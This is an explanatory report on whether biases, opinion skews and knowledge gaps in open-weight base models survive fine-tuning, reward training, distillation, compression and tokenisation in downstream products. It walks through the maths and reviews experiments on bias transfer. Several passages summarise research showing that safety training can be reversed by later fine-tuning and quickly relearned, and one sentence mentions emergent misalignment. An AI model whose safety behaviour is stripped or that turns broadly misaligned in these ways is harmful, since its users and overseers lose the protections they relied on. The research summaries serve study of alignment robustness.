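# Do Open-Weight Language Models Pass Their Biases and Gaps to the Systems Built on Them?

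## Open-weight models, the systems built on them, and the claim to be tested

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its maker also publishes the training data. Alibaba, Meta, Google and DeepSeek all release such models. Other developers turn them into classifiers, chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and models for particular countries or languages. Few of these developers could afford to train a comparable model from scratch, so they build on an existing one. If the original model has sparse or slanted information about a country, women or a political event, does the finished product have the same problem? And does it matter who was on the team that made the original?

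Many systems start from a small number of models. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). By August 2026, Alibaba counted more than 460 released Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives. A derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights through further training, merging them with a second model's weights, or compression. The annotation rule in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) excludes models that copy only the design or code.

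*Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026) reported that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models on its own site in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The other billion or so Qwen downloads presumably came through other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. The Hugging Face count is therefore the fair one to compare with Google's, and it is still nearly five times as large.

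Counts of derivatives vary even more. Hugging Face (2026) put the Qwen family at 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" counts. Its August figure, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448. By December the number had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the platform's autumn report. All of these counts depend on uploaders naming the parent model, which is optional. *modelDNA* (2026) cites Horwitz and colleagues' finding that more than 60% of the platform's models had no documented parent, so the true number is probably higher. But a derivative isn't necessarily a product with users. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, the 200 most popular take 49.6% of all downloads, and automated pipelines inflate the download counts for small models.

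Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025, then widened their lead.

### How a model is made

The first step is choosing data. A developer gathers text, mostly from the web but also from books and computer code, then removes duplicates, spam, pages in unwanted languages and whatever else the developer's rules treat as low quality. These rules determine how much Yoruba or Bengali the model is trained on, and whether the text about a country comes mainly from its own newspapers or from foreign ones.

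Pretraining comes next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text, by minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over trillions of tokens. This objective rewards matching the text and has no separate term for truth or fairness, so it also rewards reproducing common mistakes in the corpus. A model that has had only this training is called a pretrained model.

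A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it answers. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on sample requests with good responses. In preference training, raters (people or other models) compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained towards the kind they prefer. The developer's guidelines, the raters' judgement and the law of the developer's country can all influence what the model learns at this stage, including which subjects it declines to discuss.

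Finally, the developer releases the weights, usually with a licence but without the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. An outsider who wants to know how well a model represents some group therefore usually can't examine the training data, and has to put questions to the model and measure its answers instead.

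Developers who publish weights also cannot take them back or moderate their use, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). If a developer corrects a skew in the next version, the correction does not reach copies of the old version already running in other people's products.

A base model is the released model that a downstream system starts from, whether or not its maker has post-trained it, though many engineers use "base" only for models without post-training. A downstream system is any tool or product that runs on a base model or on a derivative of one. For instance, *Qwen2.5-7B* is a pretrained model with about 7 billion parameters, and *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* is Alibaba's own post-trained version of it. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*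 (2026) describes two derivatives of the Instruct model. A volunteer made a compressed copy of it, and the chip company Nvidia combined it with one of Google's image models to make a new model. A firm that builds on Nvidia's model is therefore relying on decisions made by Alibaba, Google and Nvidia.

### From the weights to a product

Suppose a recruitment company downloads an open-weight model to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool reads a CV and a job advertisement and returns a score. The company could build it in several ways, and information can enter or leave at different points in each.

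The cheapest option is to use the model unmodified. The company gives the model the CV and the job advertisement and asks for a score. The base model's associations with a first name, a university or a country of birth can affect that score. The company still has some control, because it can choose a different model or remove names and nationalities from the CV first.

With prompt adaptation, the weights still don't change, but the company adds instructions or examples to the input. It might tell the model to consider only qualifications, and include five old CVs with the scores an experienced recruiter gave them. The instruction may suppress a skew, but the examples may introduce one if the three high-scoring candidates all went to the same university.

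With retrieval, the system searches a store of documents before scoring and adds the relevant passages to the input, such as a description of what a Nigerian accounting qualification covers. This can fill a gap in the base model, but it can also create a new one if the store has forty pages on German degrees and two lines on Nigerian ones. The search component often runs on a language model too, so a skew in that model can affect which passages the system finds.

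Fine-tuning is further training of the base model's weights on a smaller dataset for a task, language or style. Suppose the company has 50,000 past applications, each marked "hired" or "rejected", and trains the model to predict the mark. This training may overwrite the base model's associations or leave them intact, and it also brings in the preferences of everyone who made those 50,000 decisions. If the finished tool scores women lower, the cause could be the web text, the company's records, or both. Testing that tool alone can't show which, so researchers have to run the same fine-tuning on different base models, or on the same base model before and after a change, and compare the results.

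Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The company might have a large model score 100,000 CVs and then train a small, cheap model to give the same scores. None of the teacher's weights enter the student, so any skew can pass only through the teacher's answers, which the company can inspect and filter. The student is a derivative of the teacher only if it also starts from the teacher's weights, so counts of derivatives like those for Qwen can leave out distillation entirely.

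Compression makes a model smaller so that it runs on cheaper machines. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning removes some weights. Neither method needs new data or is meant to change the views a model expresses, but both could still harm performance more in a rarely used language than in English.

Real products combine these routes. It is ordinary for a product to use a compressed copy of a fine-tuned model, with retrieval and a long prompt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, shows a family tree in which a single IBM base model has 146 documented descendants. The recruitment company at the end of the chain still sets the cut-off score, and it can compare shortlisting rates across groups and let a human recruiter overrule the ranking.

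### Three things that "representative" can mean

People who worry about a base model often say it isn't representative, but Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found that the word has no single precise meaning. It can mean typicality, a proportionate match between sample and population, or something looser such as accuracy, coverage or inclusiveness. Statisticians have argued over how to select a representative sample since the late nineteenth century.

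For language models, representativeness is how well a model's content matches a stated population. It has three distinct senses. Coverage is whether groups and languages are present in enough depth to be useful. Match of opinion is whether the spread of the model's answers on contested questions resembles the spread of opinion in a population. For example, if 60% of a country's adults favour a policy and 40% oppose it, a matching model's answers would divide in about the same way. Factual accuracy and completeness is whether what the model produces about people and places is true, and whether it leaves out things that matter.

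A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might write fluent Swahili but give answers about family life that reflect Californians' views. Improving one can make another worse. If a developer samples text in proportion to the number of speakers, a language with 200,000 speakers gets almost nothing, so covering it properly requires giving it more than its share. If a third of a population believes something false about vaccines, a model that mirrors the population's opinions will repeat the falsehood a third of the time.

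For the recruitment tool, the most relevant conflict is between matching the statistics and treating an individual fairly. In a country where nine nurses in ten are women, a model that writes "she" for a nurse nine times in ten represents the workforce accurately, which may be exactly what a labour economist wants. But if the tool treats the 90% figure as evidence about who makes a suitable nurse, a well-qualified man who applies for a nursing job unfairly loses points because of a fact about other people. Forcing the model to write "he" half the time would misdescribe the workforce, and it wouldn't guarantee him a fair score either. So whether a base model is representative does not by itself show whether a product built on it is fair.

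### The claim as a chain of two links

The claim that a narrow group of developers produces narrow products has two parts. The first is that the make-up of the team affects what the base model contains. The second is that what the base model contains survives whatever the next developer does to it in building a downstream system.

Either link can hold without the other. Suppose web text associates nursing with women so strongly that any team using it would end up with much the same model. The association might then pass into every hiring tool on the market, but changing the team would not have prevented it. Or suppose a team's political judgements shape how its model answers questions about an election, but a later developer's fine-tuning replaces those answers completely, so the team's influence on them doesn't reach the product. The make-up of the team reaches the user only if both links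 hold for the same piece of content. Showing the first link with political refusals and the second with gender stereotypes would not establish that.

The second link has been studied for longer and has its own terms. Upstream bias is a systematic skew measured in the base model, such as continuing "the nurse said that" with "she" more often than with "he". Downstream bias is a skew in the finished system's behaviour on its task, such as a gap in shortlisting rates between equally qualified men and women. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) made the same distinction in experiments on four tasks. One of them, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography, is close to the recruitment case. The paper first reduced bias in a model, then fine-tuned it for the task with no further precautions against bias, and tested whether the reduction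 lasted.

The bias transfer hypothesis is the claim that skews a model acquires in pretraining carry over into its behaviour after someone adapts it to a task. Steed and colleagues tested it directly in 2022. The hypothesis is narrower than the second link, because a base model can also pick up skews in post-training, and those may be easier or harder to remove than skews from pretraining.

"Carry over" needs a number. One simple way to get it is to measure upstream bias U and downstream bias D for several base models that have all gone through the same adaptation, and fit a line:

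D = a + bU

Here b is the transfer slope, the change in downstream bias per unit change in upstream bias. The constant a is the downstream bias that would remain if upstream bias were zero, for instance because the company's own hiring records are skewed. The slope is different from the correlation, which measures only how closely the points fit the line. If three base models have upstream gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points, and the tools built on them have gaps of 1, 2 and 3 points, the correlation is perfect but the slope is 0.1, so nine tenths of the difference between the models has disappeared. A paper that reports only the correlation could lead readers to think that nearly all of the difference had transferred.

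A common way to measure either kind of bias is to use a matched pair, two test questions with the same structure that differ only in the sensitive feature. For the recruitment tool, the pair could be two copies of the same CV, one listing a nursing diploma from Manila and the other a diploma from Madrid. If the diplomas are equivalent, a consistent difference in score across many such pairs is a skew. Otherwise, the test counts relevant information as bias, so choosing the pairs takes some knowledge of the subject.

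In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA listed as benefits cheaper entry for small companies, broader research and a better chance for outsiders to test models for bias. The societal risks it listed included abusive imagery, disinformation and discrimination. It linked discrimination to downstream developers, who can fine-tune away a model's safeguards or use it in lending or health care with little oversight. It also warned that one very popular open model could create a monoculture, with many products relying on the same base. The agency called for including diverse communities in finding and reducing bias, and argued that wider access brings more perspectives into AI development. These points about diversity mostly concern who tests and adapts a model after release, rather than who trained it.

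The NTIA report covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, because the executive order behind it set that limit. But the median open model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million, according to Hugging Face. NTIA did not decide whether open weights lead to more discrimination in downstream systems than they help researchers find and fix, and it called for more research.

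## Theory: why adaptation may keep or overwrite what a base model holds

A language model's association of engineers with men exists only in the probabilities that the model computes from its billions of weights when it processes a sentence about an engineer. A developer can't delete the association like a wrong entry in a database, and has to train the model further instead. There are good theoretical reasons to expect that this training will sometimes change the association and sometimes leave it in place.

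### How skewed text becomes skewed prediction

Suppose that in the pretraining text, "the engineer said that" comes before "he" 80% of the time and before "she" 20% of the time. If the model gives "he" a probability of p and "she" the rest, its average loss on these sentences is

L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.500. A model that gave the two words equal probability would have a loss of 0.693, so training moves it towards the proportions in the text.

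The same holds for any text. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) splits the expected loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model could remove. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's and is zero only when they are identical. In the engineer example, the entropy is 0.500 and the even-handed model's divergence is the extra 0.193. Training can reduce only the divergence, and it does so by copying the text's proportions.

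Those proportions depend on how much text each source contributes. Suppose a country's own newspapers call a change of government a "revolution" in 80% of mentions, foreign newspapers do so in 20%, and the foreign articles outnumber the domestic ones nine to one. The pooled figure is 26%, so the model will write "revolution" about a quarter of the time, a rate that matches neither group of newspapers. But the model's prediction also depends on the preceding words, so if the prompt reads like a domestic newspaper, the rate may well be closer to 80%.

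Gaps have a related cause. The training loss is an average over trillions of tokens, so a town that appears in only a handful of sentences has almost no effect on it, even if the model is badly wrong about that town.

### What survives training on rewards

Developers often do preference training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

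Training on the score alone goes badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the ideal result would be a model that produces only the single highest-scoring text, however small its lead. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its score, p₀ the starting model and p the model after training. The number β sets how much score the developer will give up to stay close to the starting model. The best solution is

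p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fan's proof takes a few lines. Set the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, and the result is ln(p/p₀) = r/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives the formula. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

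Now take a starting model that writes "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20% of the time for some job. After training, the odds are

p(he)/p(she) = 4 × exp((r_he − r_she)/β)

If the reward is the same for both words, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however much training improves the model's politeness or arithmetic. Parity requires a reward advantage for "she" of β ln 4, which is about 0.139 when β is 0.1. With the same β, an advantage of 0.05 would only lower the probability of "he" to 71%, while 0.3 would lower it to 17%. The advantage needed for parity grows with the original skew, reaching 0.46 for a model that starts at 99 to 1.

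*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a reward model that captured human preferences perfectly wouldn't solve the problem. With β = 1, the trained model's choice between two answers is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by the share of raters who prefer each answer. Suppose the starting model gives "he" a probability of 0.8 and "she" 0.2, and 70% of raters prefer "she". The product is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "he" and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for "she", so the trained model still writes "he" 63% of the time. If the starting model gives an answer a probability of zero, no reward can raise it.

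Xiao and colleagues tried to fix this skew by replacing the distance penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, which takes the starting model out of the formula. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, the text became nearly unreadable. Its perplexity, a measure of unpredictability that is usually low for natural text, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard method. They then restored the starting model only for answers it considered very unlikely. This version produced readable text and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 41% on OPT-1.3B and 29% on Llama-2-7B. The distance penalty therefore helps keep the text readable as well as preserving the skew, and reducing the skew without losing readability takes deliberate work.

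In general, adaptation changes the model behavior that its data or reward covers and may leave the rest as it was. Coverage depends partly on who the raters are. Korbak and colleagues noted that most studies of this method recruited raters only in the United States, or in the United States and Southeast Asia. If none of the raters can tell that an answer about Bolivian land law is out of date, the reward won't correct it.

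The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one subject can change answers on another. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers produces bad behaviour far outside that set. In some distillation experiments, student models have also picked up traits that were never mentioned in their training answers.

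Fan notes that the formula also describes an ideal that practical algorithms may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small and the model can't represent the ideal distribution, training drifts towards a few high-scoring answers instead. In the engineer example, the 4-to-1 odds could then become "he" nearly every time, even though the reward scored both words equally.

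### How new data can overwrite old associations

Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers usually has no distance penalty. It applies the pretraining objective to new text, so a model that fits the new data perfectly reproduces its proportions, and p₀ drops out. If "the engineer said that" is followed by "he" half the time and "she" half the time in the fine-tuning data, such a model will give each 50%, whatever it gave before. The base model influences these probabilities only while the fit is imperfect.

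Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) studied how much data that takes in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They tested four small Gemma and Qwen models on two American opinion surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question with fixed answers. They measured how often two independent answers match. If people split 60/40 on a question, two people's answers match 52% of the time. Two answers from a model that splits 95/5 match 90.5% of the time, for a ratio of 1.74.

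Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, with the worst ratios on the World Values Survey. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real respondents' answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for all twelve combinations of model and survey. That is a small dataset by commercial standards; the recruitment company has 50,000 marked applications. But fine-tuning on a very small dataset can make a model much worse. The Qwen model that started closest to the human level at first rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one American survey, then recovered as the dataset grew.

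This is good evidence that fine-tuning can undo a base model's narrowness on questions the data directly addresses. It is weaker evidence about opinions, because the matching rate is the same whether a population splits 80/20 for a policy or 80/20 against it. A model could therefore match how divided a population is but get the majority view wrong.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in image models tended to remain after fine-tuning, even when the new data didn't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned image models can inherit biases, but that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with a negligible loss in performance. These results are compatible, because data that lacks a bias may not change it, like a reward that is equal for "he" and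 "she", while a developer who knows about the bias can choose data that counteracts it.

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally erase what a model has learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

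The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the tuned and original models on the new task. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning stayed close to the original model even without a distance penalty, because it trains on the model's own answers and so mostly reweights what was already likely. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have produced. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues also ran supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

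The relationship is probably looser than those figures suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain about a quarter of the variation. It also found cases where larger divergence did not come with more forgetting.

Forgetting only partly supports the argument that downstream developers overwrite upstream bias, because the benchmarks measured skills such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions, not stereotypes. These might fade at the same rate, faster, or not at all. Forgetting may also fail to remove bias from many products, because companies choose a base model for its general competence and prefer methods that preserve it. Those methods keep the model close to its original state, so they may well preserve its biases too.

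### Narrow outputs

An association can also survive in the weights without reaching the user if the product's output has no way to express it. A chatbot writes at length on any subject, and its frequent choices of pronouns and examples can reveal such associations. A spam filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", so whatever its base model associates with engineers or elections can affect users only by changing that label.

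The recruitment tool is in between. Suppose the base model's associations take 2 points off the score of every applicant with a foreign diploma, and the company shortlists everyone who scores 60 or more out of 100. The penalty changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise have scored at least 60 but less than 62. If few people are in that range, the shortlist will look almost fair even though all these applicants' scores are skewed. If the company raises the cut-off to a score where many of them are bunched together, the same skew will exclude far more people. Restricting the output to a single label, such as "shortlisted" or "rejected", therefore limits how often an association changes the outcome, but not how much harm it does when it does so.

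### Why later training may undo earlier training

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argued that this makes its effects easy to reverse, a property they call elasticity. Their theorem treats a model as a compressor of several datasets. Training the model on a small new dataset worsens its compression of each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. They compare the larger dataset to the stiffer of two springs joined end to end, which stretches less. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as post-training, the post-training behaviour would degrade roughly 10,000 times as fast as the pretraining behaviour.

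The experiments matter more than the theorem because the theorem assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

Researchers tested what they call resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 2 and one of Llama 3 on three datasets, and saved a copy of the model after each third of the data. Each copy answered a set of new prompts. The researchers then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training loss was lower in the first direction, back towards the earlier model, in all 27 comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the loss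 was 0.159 going back one step and 0.202 going forward. In the closest comparison, it was 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward.

The consistency is impressive, but training loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it depends on how unpredictable the target answers are as well as how far the model is from them. If the later copies gave more varied answers, the forward loss would be higher even without any resistance.

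The other experiment tested rebound, a quick return towards the pretrained model. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on the most positive examples lost the positive behaviour fastest after a small amount of negative training, and the decline then levelled off. The initial decline was steeper in larger Qwen models (they tried 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of the small model TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

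If this applies to social and political content, a skew from pretraining should outlast a correction the maker added afterwards. A company that fine-tunes Alibaba's Instruct model on its own records could remove the correction without noticing, and end up with a model whose associations are closer to the pretrained model's. But Ji and colleagues measured film-review sentiment and the safety of answers, so this remains an extrapolation.

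Later work has supported rebound but complicated the explanation. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that rebound happens in both directions. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of benign training, just as safe models quickly became unsafe. Rebound also depended on how varied the earlier training was. They taught models safe behaviour with four datasets, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles, and then fine-tuned them further. Models that had learned from narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later data was Alpaca, which has nothing particular to do with safety. This suggests that a correction taught to a base model through varied examples will last longer in other people's derivatives.

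Huang and colleagues also taught a model a behaviour, trained it away until the model scored about the same as before, and then taught the behaviour again. The longer the original training, the faster the model relearned. Elasticity doesn't explain this, because a model that had simply returned to its pretrained state would have no trace of the earlier training. A derivative can therefore pass a test for some bias and still reacquire it unusually quickly. The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale.

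*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on elasticity and attributes the reversion mainly to examples whose fine-tuning target differs most from the model's own prediction. If that is right, a downstream developer could limit the reversion by screening for such examples.

### The tokeniser

Further training can change a model's weights, but it does not change the tokeniser. This is a fixed list of tokens, with rules for cutting text into them, that the maker chooses before pretraining. The list usually comes from strings that are common in a sample of text, so a common English word gets one token while a word in a rarely sampled language is split into many. Most derivatives keep the original tokeniser. Each token has its own set of learned numbers at the model's input, and if a developer replaces the list, those numbers no longer match and the model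 needs more training to process text with the new tokens.

In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) measured the effect on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven tokenisers from 2023 and 2024. For each tokeniser, he divided the number of tokens in each language's version by the number in the English version. With the newest commercial tokeniser he tested, from 2024, Amharic needed 6.8 times as many tokens as English and Yoruba 3.1 times. Bengali needed only 1.7 times as many, down from 6.1 with the 2023 tokeniser in the same family, so makers can reduce the gap by giving a language enough room in the vocabulary.

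The number of tokens a text needs also depends on the open model. Amharic took 3.8 times as many tokens as English with Qwen 2.5's tokeniser and 7.7 times as many with DeepSeek-V3's. Users pay more wherever a provider charges by the token, and they can fit less text into the model at once. At a ratio of 6.8, an input limit of 8,000 tokens holds as much Amharic text as about 1,200 tokens of English.

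Câmara also tested Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese. Its ratios for Guarani and Quechua were 1.61 and 1.21, about 24% below the best of the other tokenisers. He suggests this is partly because the two languages share some spelling with Portuguese. But these ratios are relative to English under the same tokeniser, and a Portuguese vocabulary may well need more tokens for English. If Tucano needs 31% more than the commercial tokeniser does, the saving for Guarani disappears. Tucano also can't encode many other scripts, and replaces up to half of some texts with a marker for unknown characters.

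Câmara discloses that he founded LUA Vision, a Brazilian company that develops language models and is designing its own tokeniser. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about his broader case against adapting foreign models, but the token counts are easy to check because the texts and tokenisers are public.

Câmara's broader claim is that a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's knowledge and opinions along with its tokeniser. The survey results of Skobelev and colleagues don't settle whether this is true of opinions. They show that fine-tuning can restore the variety of a model's answers, but not that it changes which views the model favours. Câmara's case is stronger on missing knowledge. He cites Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning and make up more false ones as they learn them. Changing the odds between "he" and "she"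 may take fairly little data, since the model already knows both words. Teaching it the history of a region that its pretraining text barely mentioned is much harder. Even an inherited tokeniser can be improved. Churchill and Skiena, whom Câmara also cites, proposed adding tokens to existing models, which lowered the cost for 12 languages with little training text.

### Why correlation does not measure the amount transferred

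Since theory allows both persistence and overwriting, experiments have to measure how much gets through. Suppose four base models have upstream gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and a company builds a hiring tool on each in the same way. Here are three invented outcomes, with the transfer slope and the constant from the fitted line:

| Downstream gaps | Correlation | Transfer slope | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
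| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 15, 10, 40, 35 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 31, 32, 33, 34 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 30 |

Downstream gaps of 15, 10, 40 and 35 give a lower correlation than gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4, yet they preserve nine times as much of the difference between base models. Correlation doesn't measure how much of that difference is preserved, because its formula divides by the spread of the downstream gaps, so shrinking them all tenfold leaves it unchanged. The strong correlations that researchers have found under prompting therefore don't show by themselves how much of the difference between base models is preserved.

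The tools with gaps of 31 to 34 points are all badly biased. Although the correlation is perfect, switching to the best base model would reduce the gap by only 3 points, so the company would do better to look at its own hiring records.

The slope has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the scale. Taking logarithms of the odds in the reward formula gives

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + (r_he − r_she)/β

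On this scale the slope is exactly 1, so the reward moves every base model by the same amount and preserves the differences between them. In percentages, the differences can grow or shrink. Take two base models that write "he" 60% and 90% of the time, with β at 0.1. A reward advantage for "she" of 0.139 brings them to 27% and 69%, so the difference between them grows from 30 points to 42. An advantage of 0.5 brings them to 1% and 6%, and the difference shrinks to 5 points. An experimenter who saw only those last percentages might conclude that training had erased the association, when it had only pushed both percentages close to zero. On a prompt that the reward didn't cover, the formula still gives 60% and 90%.

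## Experiments that fine-tune a base model for a task

Researchers separate the base model's influence on a finished tool from the task data's influence by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If making the base model more or less biased changes the tool's bias, bias transfers from the base model. If changing the task data, such as a company's hiring records, changes the tool's bias, the company has some control over that bias.

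From 2020 to 2023, most of these experiments used models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words and whose basic versions have little more than 100 million parameters. These models don't chat, and a developer turns one into a classifier by adding a small output layer, called a classification head, and training the whole model on labelled examples. They are old, but small open models remain popular.

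### Changing the base model

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran the first direct test of the bias transfer hypothesis. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. For a second task, they fine-tuned it to detect toxic comments, using just under 130,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

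For occupations, they measured upstream bias with sentences such as "she is a surgeon". They took the probability p that the model gives the sentence with each pronoun, and divided it by the probability π with the occupation hidden, which corrects for one pronoun being more common overall:

U = ln(p_she/π_she) − ln(p_he/π_he)

Downstream bias compares how often the finished classifier recognises, say, surgeons whose biographies use "she" and surgeons whose biographies use "he":

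D = ln(TPR_she/TPR_he)

TPR (true positive rate) is the share of actual surgeons that the classifier labels as surgeons. The classifier saw biographies with pronouns removed, so it could infer gender only from other words, such as "mother".

For toxicity, upstream bias was how negative the model's words were when it completed sentences like "a gay person is ...". Downstream bias was how often the classifier flagged harmless comments mentioning each of 50 identity terms as toxic, compared with its overall false positive rate.

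Steed and colleagues then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. They added random noise to its word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the model's input. They also tried SentDebias, which finds the direction in the embeddings that separates "he" words from "she" words and subtracts it. In the most drastic version, they replaced all the model's weights with random numbers, which erased its pretraining.

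The occupation gaps hardly changed. After fine-tuning, the model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps as ordinary RoBERTa, with a correlation of 0.93. SentDebias reduced upstream bias, but however strongly the researchers applied it, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography used "he" rather than "she".

In the toxicity task, the correlation was lower, at 0.64. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. The toxicity classifier without pretraining was only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for ordinary RoBERTa, so its errors may have had other causes.

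Upstream and downstream bias were still correlated in ordinary RoBERTa, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that this was because web text and online biographies reflect the same society. To check, they fitted a regression across all versions of the model:

D = β₀ + β₁U + β₂S + controls

S is the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she", and the controls account for differences between models and between test sentences. β₁, the transfer slope with the task data held constant, was tiny and had the wrong sign. Lowering U by 0.3, roughly what SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with a 0.5% rise in the ratio of true positive rates. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in that ratio.

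The base model mattered more in the toxicity task than in the other task, though still less than the task data. An increase of one standard deviation in the base model's negative sentiment towards a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, and a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the task data was associated with 6.3% more.

### Changing the task data

Steed and colleagues removed biographies from the task data until "he" and "she" were equally common in each occupation. The gaps stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after the change, although changing the task data should help if it explains most of the bias.

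They also deleted comments that mentioned identity terms from the toxicity data. With the ordinary pretrained RoBERTa, the pattern of bias survived even when they deleted every such comment (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern). It disappeared only when they also skipped pretraining, which brought the correlation down to 0.09. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled the word "gay" as toxic even by itself. They suggest that the model learned this from web pages that use the word as an insult.

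For identity terms, the base model and the task data were each enough to produce the same bias, so removing it from only one does little. The paper's advice to concentrate on the fine-tuning data is sound for the biographies, where hundreds of thousands of examples directly connect gendered language with occupations. It is less convincing for a company that has already cleaned its data, because the remaining bias comes from the base model. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* found the same kind of persistence in image models.

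Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this at the bank Wells Fargo, with BERT in place of RoBERTa. They too found that altering the base model had little effect and that balancing the pronouns didn't help. They then deleted the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's embeddings from the biographies. This reduced the gap in every occupation for the pretrained model.

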